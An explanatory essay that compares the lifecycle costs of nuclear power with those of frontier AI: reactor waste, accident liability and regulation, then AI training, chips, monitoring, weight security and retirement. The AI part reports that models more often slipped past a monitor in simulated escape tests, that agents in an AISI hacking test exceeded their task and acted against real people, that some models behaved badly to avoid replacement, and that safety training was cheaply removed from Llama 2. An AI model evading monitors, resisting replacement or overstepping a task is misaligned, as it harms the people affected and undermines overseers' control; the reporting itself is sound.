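Nuclear power is a better test than weapons of whether cost restrains a technology. Governments buy weapons out of fear, but a power station has to produce electricity at a price someone will pay, so cost ought to matter more. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s, and no American reactor begun after 1978 was finished until 2023, according to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how societies respond to powerful technologies.

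Some people think reactors have large long-term costs that rules merely made owners face. Others think regulators created much of the cost and so stopped the technology without ever deciding to. Neither explanation is complete, because interest rates also rose and electricity demand grew much more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973. American utilities cancelled orders for more than 100 reactors, many of them before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

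### Who pays for the later costs

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, requires owners to show they can pay for decommissioning, usually by building up a trust fund. Dismantling a large reactor typically costs $500 million to $1 billion. The NRC lets owners assume that the fund will earn 2% a year after inflation, so an owner who expects to pay $800 million in 40 years must save about $13 million a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so saving that amount adds 0.17 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour.

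Spent fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years. Under a 1982 law, utilities paid the federal government 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour to dispose of it, and the government was to start taking it away by 31 January 1998. The government has never opened a permanent storage site, so the fuel is still at the power stations. Utilities sued for the cost of keeping it and had received $6.9 billion by 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2018). By late 2024 the total was about $11 billion, and the Energy Department expected to owe over $30 billion more.

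Taxpayers pay these damages, because a court ruled that the government couldn't take them from the fund utilities had paid into, which holds more than $45 billion. The department stopped charging the fee in 2014, after another court found that it had no credible plan for disposal, so reactor owners now pay nothing towards disposal.

The worst accidents would cost more than any utility owns, which is an example of the judgment-proof problem. Congress dealt with this in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it renewed in 2024 until 2065. The owner of a large power station must buy $500 million of insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, paying no more than about $25 million per reactor each year. With some 95 reactors, the total comes to about $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond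 that, and Congress would decide whether to pay the rest.

The Japanese government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than ¥23 trillion, or roughly $150 billion, about nine times what the American pool could pay. The world's reactors have together run for about 20,000 years, with two accidents on this scale, Fukushima and Chernobyl. If that record is a fair guide, the expected cost is $15 million per reactor per year, though this is only a rough estimate because it rests on two accidents.

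For comparison, the two newest American reactors, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, cost roughly $35 billion to build instead of the expected $14 billion. The table spreads the $35 billion over 40 years of output.

| Cost | Cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Decommissioning | 0.17 |
| Waste disposal, at the old federal fee | 0.10 |
| Major accidents, at the historical rate | 0.19 |
| Building Vogtle, at a 3% discount rate | 9 |
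| Building Vogtle, at a 7% discount rate | 15 |

The later costs add up to about half a cent, or 3–5% of the cost of construction. Even if waste disposal went 238% over budget, the average overrun in Flyvbjerg's records, the total would stay below one cent. Britain's enormous clean-up bill at Sellafield comes mostly from early military work and reprocessing, so it is a poor guide to the cost of retiring an ordinary power station.

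### The case that the costs are real

The table shows that waste and decommissioning did not make reactors too expensive. A better argument that nuclear power's own costs held it back is that much of the construction cost comes from preventing accidents. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, using a candle to look for air leaks, set fire to cables that controlled safety equipment. The NRC later required better fire barriers and more separation between cables. Even the Cato Institute, a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, cites the fire as evidence that some of the standards had a justification.

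Reactors have also struggled financially after their owners had paid for construction. Tomich (2026), in *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch*, reports that, before the recent surge in demand, low wholesale power prices were pushing owners to close reactors early. Illinois twice passed laws to rescue its plants. Construction rules can't explain these losses because the building costs were already sunk, but rules about staffing and security may have added to the plants' running costs.

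Whether nuclear plants get built also seems to depend on who bears the risk of a cost overrun. Kaufman reports in *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium* that nuclear construction stopped in every state that opened its electricity market to competition. Power companies in those states can't count on charging their customers for an overrun, and few are large enough to absorb one. Vogtle's main owner is a regulated monopoly that could pass much of the cost on to its customers. We would expect this pattern if costs restrain only the owners who have to pay them.

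### The case that regulators created the cost

AI Impacts describes a "regulatory ratchet", in which the NRC kept tightening its rules until new reactors became uneconomical. The most damaging changes came during construction, when builders had to tear out finished work and redo it.

Delay is expensive even when it involves no extra work. Suppose a utility borrows $1 billion a year for six years at 7% interest. It will owe about $7.2 billion when the reactor is finished. If a rule change then prevents the reactor from opening for four years, the debt grows to $9.4 billion.

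NRC rules also require owners to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", even when doses are already below the legal limit. The engineer Jack Devanney argues that this standard has no natural stopping point, because if reactors became cheaper, their owners could afford more protection and a regulator could reasonably ask for it.

Regulators' incentives push in the same direction. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, points out that regulators take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong, but get little credit if it goes well and no blame for refusing good projects.

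Coal strengthens this case. Smoke from coal-fired power stations killed many thousands of Americans a year in the 1970s and 1980s, and the owners paid for very little of the harm. If a government makes reactor owners pay for their risks but lets coal owners ignore theirs, utilities will burn more coal, so even a nuclear safety rule that is sensible in itself can lead to more deaths.

### California's ban and the Supreme Court

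In 1976 California banned new reactors until its Energy Commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated method of permanent waste disposal. Two utilities challenged the law in 1978, arguing that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission in 1983. It agreed that a state could not ban reactors on safety grounds. But states had always decided whether they needed a new power station and whether it made economic sense, and California described its concern as economic. A committee of the state's legislature had called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning". If storage pools filled up, utilities might face unpredictable costs or have to shut reactors down.

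The utilities replied that the law was not really about cost, since any approved disposal method would lift the ban, however expensive it was. The Court answered that nobody could estimate the cost until the government had chosen a method. It also declined to investigate California's true motive, because legislators vote for the same law for different reasons and the state could have blocked reactors one at a time on economic grounds anyway.

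California had refused to allow new reactors because nobody could say what retiring them would cost. The economic argument was fairly weak. Disposal would have to cost dozens of times the old federal fee before it rivalled the cost of building Vogtle, and owners have since avoided shutdowns by moving old fuel from pools into dry casks. The ruling also gave states a legal reason to talk about cost even if they were worried about radiation. Legislators' statements about cost are therefore poor evidence of why they banned reactors.

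California's commission has never made the finding that would lift the ban, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026). This temporary condition has lasted fifty years because it depended on a federal programme that the state did not control.

### States that have lifted their bans

Fourteen states, including Rhode Island and California, adopted restrictions on new reactors from the mid-1970s onwards, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which promotes advanced reactors. Six have fully repealed them since 2016: first Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia, then Illinois and New Jersey in 2026. Connecticut has partly lifted its ban. By the industry's count, in World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear*, eight states still have long-standing bans or restrictions: California, Hawaii, Maine,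 Massachusetts, Minnesota, Oregon, Rhode Island and Vermont.

New Jersey used to require an approved method of waste disposal before anyone could build a nuclear plant. Under a law Governor Mikie Sherrill signed in April, safe storage that meets NRC rules is enough (Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026)).

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois vetoed a similar repeal in 2023, saying that large reactors were "so costly to build that they will cause exorbitant ratepayer-funded bailouts", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Illinois lifts moratorium on new large nuclear reactors*. He signed one in January 2026, though reactors had not become noticeably cheaper and the country still had nowhere to put the waste.

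Demand for electricity had changed, in large part because of new data centres. Tomich adds that Democratic governors want to meet their climate goals while federal support for renewable energy is shrinking, and that the Trump administration is offering billions of dollars for nuclear power. Lobbying has probably helped too. The Climate and Development Lab's *Nuking Renewables?* (2026) describes a broad coalition for nuclear power in state legislatures, including utilities, business associations, conservative groups and labour unions. As with landmines, governments changed their minds when the benefits seemed to grow, even though the later costs had not changed.

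California has moved more slowly. In the spring, lawmakers changed a bill to end the state's nuclear ban into one that called for a study instead (ExchangeMonitor, *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban*, 2026). Opponents quoted the 1983 ruling and said nobody could yet work out the full cost of a reactor. The legislature passed the bill in August (Penn, *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, 2026), and it has since become law. The study is due by January 2028, according to CalMatters.

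None of the four states that repealed their bans before 2026 has brought a new reactor into service. Most states never had a ban, and they have built very little either. In 2017 utilities in South Carolina abandoned two half-built reactors after spending about $9 billion. The bans therefore can't explain much of the American decline. New Jersey seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Three months after repealing its ban, it set up a competition to procure at least 1,100 megawatts of new nuclear power (World Nuclear News' *New Jersey launches procurement process for new nuclear* (2026)).

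### Construction costs in other countries

If reactors are inherently expensive, they should be expensive everywhere. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus tested this in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (2016) by comparing 349 reactors in seven countries. They used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest, as if each reactor were built in a night.

Among US reactors finished before the Three Mile Island accident, those begun in 1972 cost nearly three times as much as those begun in 1967, so the accident can't have started the increase. French costs rose much more slowly. Japanese costs were roughly stable after 1980, and South Korean costs fell by about half between the early 1970s and 2008.

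The study is good evidence that large cost increases are avoidable, but weaker evidence that American regulators caused them, because South Korea differed in other ways. Its single state-owned utility built similar reactors one after another, while dozens of American utilities ordered different designs. South Korean prosecutors also discovered in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, so some of the savings may have come from lax quality control.

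Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected in a 2017 reply that overnight costs leave out interest, which is large when projects run late. They also doubted the South Korean figures, which came from the utility and outsiders could not check. Including interest would probably make the American record look even worse, because American projects were delayed so long.

Recent projects in France, Finland and Britain have also cost far more than planned, often over twice the original estimate. Their regulators are independent of the NRC, so the NRC's rules can't fully explain the overruns. But all these countries had gone years without building a reactor and had lost experienced workers and suppliers.

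### What made American reactors more expensive

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, found that 72% of the increase in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than from concrete, steel or the workers who put them in place. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Builders of recent plants installed materials up to 13 times more slowly than the industry expected.

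Later plants built to an existing design also cost more than the first one, according to MIT News. The design itself doesn't easily explain this, because builders should have improved with practice. Changing rules or bad management could explain the increase.

The indirect costs are the best evidence for critics of the regulators. In the records behind the 72% figure, most of the increase came from work to prove that a plant met its requirements, including regulatory reviews, inspections and testing. But that work also included design reviews and project control, which any competent builder would need. A plant's accounts rarely show whether a particular engineer was there to satisfy the NRC or to correct a contractor's mistake.

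In *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) compared two cost models of the same reactor, both for plants entering service in 1987.

| | Well-run project | Typical project |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost before interest (1987 dollars) | $1.46 billion | $2.53 billion |
| Construction time | 72 months | 98 months |

The well-run project cost 42% less than the typical one, though both had the same regulator. Including interest, the typical project cost an extra $1.31 billion. Rework caused 47.7% of that extra cost, low productivity caused 30.1%, and interest and late supplies made up the rest. Forsyth and colleagues attributed 36.1% of the rework to the regulator, or about 17% of the extra cost.

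The 17% figure is uncertain because it depends on the scores that Forsyth and colleagues chose for the competence of the designers and builders. They picked plausible scores, then attributed the remaining rework to the regulator. The comparison also leaves out any regulatory cost that both projects paid, so it does not measure how much cheaper a well-run reactor would have been under the 1967 rules.

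Regulation and problems with the project itself both added to the cost of the Vogtle nuclear plant. In 2009 the NRC began requiring new designs to withstand the impact of a large aircraft, so the reactor's outer building needed a redesign. But the builders also started with incomplete designs, received faulty prefabricated sections and used about a third more labour than planned. The reactor's supplier, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017.

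### How blocking a technology can keep it expensive

Korzekwa adds an effect that ordinary cost comparisons miss. Many technologies get cheaper by a constant percentage each time the total amount built doubles:

c(Q) = c(1) × Q^(−b)

Here Q is the total capacity built so far, c(Q) is the cost of the next unit, and b measures how fast builders learn. If b is 0.32, each doubling of Q cuts the cost by 20%. When a government blocks construction, Q stops growing, the cost stays high, and the high cost becomes a reason not to build. Korzekwa reports that nuclear power followed a curve like this until about 1970, when costs in the United States and France began to rise.

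The United States may have lost savings from experience by building fewer reactors than projected. If reactors had supplied the projected 55.8% of electricity rather than 20%, the country would have had about 2.8 times as much nuclear capacity. If costs fell 20% with each doubling of capacity, new reactors would have been roughly 28% cheaper. That saving is substantial but far smaller than the tenfold increase in construction costs that Korzekwa attributes to American safety oversight. Oversight alone is hard to accept as the explanation for a tenfold increase, because Eash-Gates and colleagues found many other causes. They also found that later plants cost more, which makes it doubtful that American builders would have learned so steadily.

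Korzekwa draws on case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, two of which concern other technologies. One is about reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, which might cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion. Opponents have stopped even small experiments, partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe, which can't be done without experiments. The other is about deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines, which might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Korzekwa is less sure that the rarity of such trials has made researchers worse at them.

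In all three cases the benefits would have gone mostly to the general public. A company that replaced coal with nuclear power could not have charged people for cleaner air. Korzekwa considers this the main reason to doubt that the cases show people resisting a strong temptation. A modest regulatory cost may therefore be enough to stop a technology that is very valuable to society but only slightly profitable for its owner.

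### The 2025 order to reform the regulator

President Trump's executive order of 23 May 2025 treats regulation as a main cause of the decline. It required the NRC to decide within 18 months on applications to build and operate new reactors and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. It also required the commission to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk.

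Licensing has become faster. In December 2025 the NRC finished its safety review of a reactor that the company TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, about 18 months after accepting the application and nine months ahead of schedule. A new licensing route for advanced designs took effect in April 2026. Trump's order can't be the only cause, since the TerraPower review was already a year old when he signed it and Congress had required the new route in 2019.

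In September a House committee unanimously approved six bills to address remaining problems at the NRC in areas such as mandatory hearings, staffing and transparency. Finan (2026) argues in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* that the reforms will last only if they make the commission more efficient without weakening safety oversight or public confidence.

Faster licensing probably won't save much by itself, because developers spend most of their money after they get permission to build. If a company has spent $1 billion by the time it applies, a decision two years sooner saves it about $145 million in interest at 7%, less than half a per cent of what Vogtle cost. Changes to what the NRC requires builders to install, inspect and document could save far more, but nobody has yet completed a power station under the new rules, so there is no construction cost to compare.

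### How much of the cost each side can claim

Decommissioning, waste and accidents would cost money whatever the law said, so almost all of these costs count as nuclear power's own rather than as costs of its rules. But they come to only a few per cent of the cost of a new reactor, and under the law taxpayers bear a good deal of them.

The American evidence on construction supports only a wide range, with regulation probably accounting for between a fifth and a little over half of the cost growth of the 1970s and 1980s. The low end is close to the share of overruns that Forsyth and colleagues attribute to the regulator. The high end is based on the assumption that most of the growth in indirect costs came from satisfying the NRC. Poor management, unfinished designs and slow work explain most of the rest. For Vogtle, the regulator's share was probably near the low end, because the main rules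 were settled before most of the work began.

Some of the cost that regulation added paid for real protection, as the Browns Ferry fire suggests. Nobody has measured how much, so the needless cost is smaller than the total that regulation added by an unknown amount.

The critics are more clearly right that the restraint was unplanned, at least nationally. Congress never voted to stop reactor construction. It passed the Price-Anderson Act partly to encourage the industry, and kept renewing it during more than thirty years when hardly anyone started building a new reactor.

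## What advanced AI costs over its life and who pays

Retiring an AI model, like retiring a nuclear reactor, costs very little compared with creating it. But a reactor can run for sixty years, while a leading AI model may have a better rival within months. The developer's largest recurring cost is therefore the research that leads to the next model.

The best evidence comes from two American developers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 because it planned to sell shares to the public. The audited 2025 accounts of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reached the press in June. Both get much of their computing power, or compute, from other companies.

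### Research and training

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict very large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high.

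That ceiling gives a rough price for a training run. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get about 40% of that. At this speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, a fairly low price, the run costs $140 million. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) describes a much more expensive deal, in which Anthropic rents more than 220,000 chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. That is up to $7.80 per chip-hour, or about $540 million for the run.

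Even $540 million is little more than 1% of what Anthropic spends on compute in a year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the total at close to $40 billion, based on the third quarter of 2026. Final training runs are therefore a small part of the cost of leading the field, even if a developer completes several a year. Much of the rest pays for experiments, many of which fail, and for generating training data.

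OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, about $19 billion of it on research and development (财联社, *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*, 2026). Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Staff cost much less than compute. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff, including $1.1 billion in shares, and $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure (Dina, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, 2026).

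These costs are hard to assign to a single model because the same experiment may improve several. A full lifecycle estimate for one model would depend heavily on how an accountant divided the research costs among them.

### Running a model for users

Anthropic estimates that less than a third of its compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. That cost under $3 billion, and revenue was $16.3 billion, so customers paid far more than their own use cost. About $9 billion of OpenAI's 2025 costs remain after subtracting research, sales, marketing and other expenses. If most of that went to running models, it took a far larger share of revenue than at Anthropic, since OpenAI's revenue was $13 billion. The two companies' figures cover different periods, though, and OpenAI had many more users who paid nothing.

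The cost of serving customers depends on demand, because a model that nobody uses needs almost no compute. A missile force, by contrast, needs crews and guards even if nobody ever fires a missile. A developer can therefore avoid most of this cost in principle, unless it has signed a long contract for chips.

### How long the chips last

Companies spread the price of a chip over the years they expect to use it. Dina describes a $63 billion deal in which banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a new company to buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. If the whole sum went on chips, they would cost $10.5 billion a year over six years, or $21 billion a year over three. Interest at 7% would raise those figures to about $13 billion and $24 billion.

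Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show how much the lifespan of chips could matter to a developer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives an operating loss of $693 million, which implies operating costs of about $17 billion. The table is based on the assumptions that half of the compute bill reflects the price of chips that last six years, and that suppliers pass on the full cost if the chips last only three.

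| First half of 2026, in billions | Chips last six years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $4.5 | $8.9 |
| Electricity, buildings, networks and suppliers' profit | $4.5 | $4.5 |
| Staff and all other costs | $8.0 | $8.0 |
| Total (rounded) | $17.0 | $21.5 |
| Operating loss | $0.7 | $5.2 |

Halving the life of the chips raises total costs by about 26%. The increase is 21% if chips account for 40% of the compute bill and 32% if they account for 60%. A company close to breaking even would make a large loss without buying anything extra.

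Chip owners disagree about how long their hardware will stay useful. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its own to five and a half. Later that year the investor Michael Burry argued that two or three years was more realistic.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a chip to last. An old chip may still work but do far less for each unit of electricity than a new one. Its owner should keep running it as long as it earns more than it costs to run, because the purchase price is already spent. The chips in the SpaceX deal draw a little over 300 megawatts. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, running them all year would cost about $210 million in electricity, or 1.4% of the $15 billion rent. At that rent, a chip would be worth running for a long time, unless the site was short of power and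 a new chip could use the same electricity better.

The same figures suggest that switching off existing chips would save very little. Not buying the next ones would save far more.

### Testing and monitoring

Developers test a model before they release it and monitor it afterwards. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company oversees the AI agents working on its own systems, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports the results. One automatic system checks each action before an agent carries it out. In August 2026 Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions and found that this system had blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 in the month. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. About 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

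Automation makes monitoring AI agents affordable, since no company could hire enough people to read a billion decisions. The cost of automated monitoring grows with use, because if agents do ten times as much work, the monitors have to read about ten times as much.

The dollar cost of safety work is uncertain. The estimate in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) covers only one week, 13 to 20 July. If two-thirds of Anthropic's compute spending goes to research and development, 6% of that would be about $400 million a quarter at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic cautioned that safety research often needs less compute than training does, so the share understates the effort. The share also excludes the salaries of safety staff. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want developers to publish audited breakdowns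 of their compute, with a separate category for the systems that check for misuse.

Monitoring may also be getting less effective. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models before release, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. In one set of tests, AISI told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, and recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

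Developers commonly use one AI model to read another's actions and reasoning. If the reasoning becomes less informative, they must find another way to detect bad behaviour, and AISI thinks no other method can fully replace reading it yet. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than they had expected. A developer could respond by spending more on oversight or by accepting a greater risk. Accepting the risk would resemble the neglect of the drains at Pirbright, because the developer would keep earning money from the model.

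Testing can be hazardous too. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had gone well beyond their assigned task and acted against real people. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and put several teams to work on security, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how AISI designs tests. By 1 October it could resume most testing.

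British taxpayers paid for that work, but the sums are small by the industry's standards. The government started AISI's predecessor in 2023 with £100 million, a little more than Anthropic now spends on compute in a day.

### Securing the weights

A trained model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has a copy and enough chips can run it. Custody of a model therefore means keeping its weights secret. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

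Neither Dina's breakdown of Anthropic's costs nor 财联社's breakdown of OpenAI's has a separate line for security. Security spending is presumably spread across staff, software and data centres, much as the cost of guarding warheads is included in the cost of running a base. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal a model and defined five levels of protection. They thought no developer could yet reach the highest level, which would stop determined theft attempts by the most capable states.

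Guards can detect a stolen warhead by counting the ones that remain. Someone who steals an AI model's weights copies them and leaves the original in place, so the developer may never find out. The developer also can't undo the theft by recovering the stolen copy, because the thief can first make another at almost no cost.

In 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, with little lasting effect. It released the weights of the next version openly.

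Many developers now publish weights on purpose, which lets researchers study how a model works and lets businesses run it without depending on the developer. The best of these open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the best closed models. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) contrasts AI models, which spread cheaply once their weights are out, with nuclear technology, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure.

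Once a model is stolen or released, the developer's upkeep no longer limits who can use it, because users don't have to pay for the developer's researchers, testers or monitors. Running one copy of the trillion-weight model would take about 16 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or roughly $30 to $125 an hour at the chip prices above. Running a million copies would still be very expensive, so chips would continue to limit large-scale use.

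The developer also can no longer monitor the model. Anthropic could block 21,000 agent actions in August only because the agents ran on its own systems. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests offers limited protection, because whoever has the weights can retrain it. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed most of the safety training from one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

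Someone who copies a model's weights also gets much of the skill that went into making it. Unlike a stolen design for a biological weapon, a stolen model works as well for the thief as it did for the developer, though the thief would still need expertise to run it efficiently or improve it. A stolen model stops improving and soon falls behind the best ones, but it could still help someone do the same harm years later unless defences have improved.

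### Successor models and long contracts

Keeping an existing model running is fairly cheap, but staying ahead of rivals is very expensive. By You's estimates, Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year from $433 million in 2023, and OpenAI's has grown threefold a year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic's share-sale documents told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to improve its own AI. Companies selling shares have to warn of risks like this, but rivals do release better models every few months.

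Whether spending on a successor model counts as upkeep depends on what the owner wants to maintain. A hospital that uses Claude to summarise notes could keep the same model for years. A company that wants the best model needs a successor as much as an old bomber needs a new engine. A developer content with its current model could immediately save most of its research budget, but it might soon lose its customers.

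Developers have also committed to future spending. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it has on hand. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 to expect a compute bill of around $600 billion, and in July gave a figure of $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. OpenAI may have decided to buy more compute, so this 43% increase is not necessarily an overrun like Sentinel's.

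Commitments vary in how binding they are. The SpaceX contract runs until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could leave after paying about $3.75 billion more, and SpaceX could take its chips back with the same notice. Anthropic also bought about half of its third-quarter compute under short-term contracts, and paid significantly more for it than for comparable compute under multi-year contracts.

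### Who pays

Investors funded most of OpenAI's spending in 2025. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, puts its revenue at $13 billion, so customers covered 38 cents of each dollar it spent. Anthropic's customers covered about 96 cents of each dollar in the first half of 2026. By the third quarter Anthropic was profitable on an adjusted measure, which typically leaves out some real costs, such as paying staff in shares.

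This may not last, because customers have promised much less than the developers have. Anthropic must pay for its compute even if its customers leave, which they can do at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If demand fell sharply, shareholders would lose money first, followed by the suppliers and lenders who have financed chips whose value depends on the same demand. Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults. Microsoft already depends heavily on OpenAI. According to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft.

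These are commercial risks, and the people taking them mostly agreed to do so. Accidents and misuse, however, can affect people who never agreed to the risk, such as those targeted in AISI's failed test. A developer, like the owner of a chemical plant, can also be judgment-proof. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover most damages one can imagine a court awarding, but not those from a pandemic that a model had helped someone start, and creditors would have claims on the same money. When someone misuses a copied model, the victims might have nobody to sue except a thief or an anonymous user.

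### Retirement

Deleting a model's weights costs almost nothing, and so does keeping them. At typical prices for online storage, about 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing 2 terabytes of weights costs around $500 a year.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they expressed about future models. Anthropic's stated reasons were that some users value particular models, researchers can learn from old ones, and in tests some models had behaved badly to avoid being replaced. It also thought models might have interests that matter morally, though it was very unsure.

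The promise covers storage, not continued service. Anthropic explained that the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it offers. Users can care a lot about continued service. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that it brought the model back for paying customers within days.

Retiring a model by deleting its weights costs very little, but a developer that preserves them has to guard them for as long as they could be dangerous, even if the model earns nothing. If the developer goes bankrupt, someone else has to take over, and creditors may see the weights as something to sell. The weights would then resemble an orphaned oil well, except that the state could delete them for almost nothing if it had the authority and knew where every copy was.

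Elon Musk's company xAI has disposed of some older versions of Grok differently, by publishing their weights. Once a model's weights are public, nobody can retire it. The physical equipment is easier to deal with, though replacing chips frequently creates a lot of electronic waste, which Makrehchi lists among AI's environmental costs.

### Rising budgets and falling costs

The largest technology companies are spending far more on AI every year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future commitments by the same four companies and Oracle. That total isn't comparable with a yearly budget because it includes leases of up to 30 years, and it also covers some items unrelated to AI.

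The cost of reaching a given level of capability is falling quickly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues put many models and tests on a common scale to compare how much compute developers needed at different dates to reach the same level. They estimated that better methods improve efficiency about sixfold a year. Kaplan likewise attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better methods rather than more compute.

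If training a model costs C today, and the compute needed to match it falls sixfold a year, then after t years the cost is

C(t) = C / 6^t

A run that costs $540 million today would cost $90 million after one year, $15 million after two and $2.5 million after three. This assumes that the trend continues, chip prices stay the same and the newcomer knows the improved methods. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because developers keep many methods secret. But methods also spread when staff change jobs and researchers publish papers, and open-weight models come with some of the improvements built in.

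Both trends can continue because developers use the savings to build better models instead of cutting their budgets. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better methods. So the leading developers pay for discoveries that later make the same capability cheaper for everyone else.

The cost of AI therefore depends on whether an owner wants the best model or only a dangerous one. If a fixed level of capability is enough to help someone cause serious harm, the price of reaching that level falls every year, however much the leading developers spend. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took Kaplan's figure of 10^26 operations as bad news for anyone hoping to slow the spread of AI. Another user replied that the figure covers most Claude models, but that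 the most capable ones may well have used more.

### Comparison with older technologies

| | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Nuclear power | Oil wells | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | Billions, plus scarce material | Much lower than for nuclear weapons | About $17.5 billion per reactor at Vogtle | Low enough for small firms | Tens of billions a year to lead, almost nothing to copy released weights |
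| Share of cost after building | About 45% for the new US missiles, bombers and submarines | Probably most, under modern disposal rules | Waste, dismantling and accidents add 3–5% to the building cost, with fuel and staff extra | Small for a productive well, large for a nearly empty one | Under a third of Anthropic's compute serves customers |
| Custody | Constant guarding of items that can be counted | Guarding and checks for leaks | Spent fuel, for thousands of years | Mainly checks for leaks | Secrecy, with no way to recall a copy |
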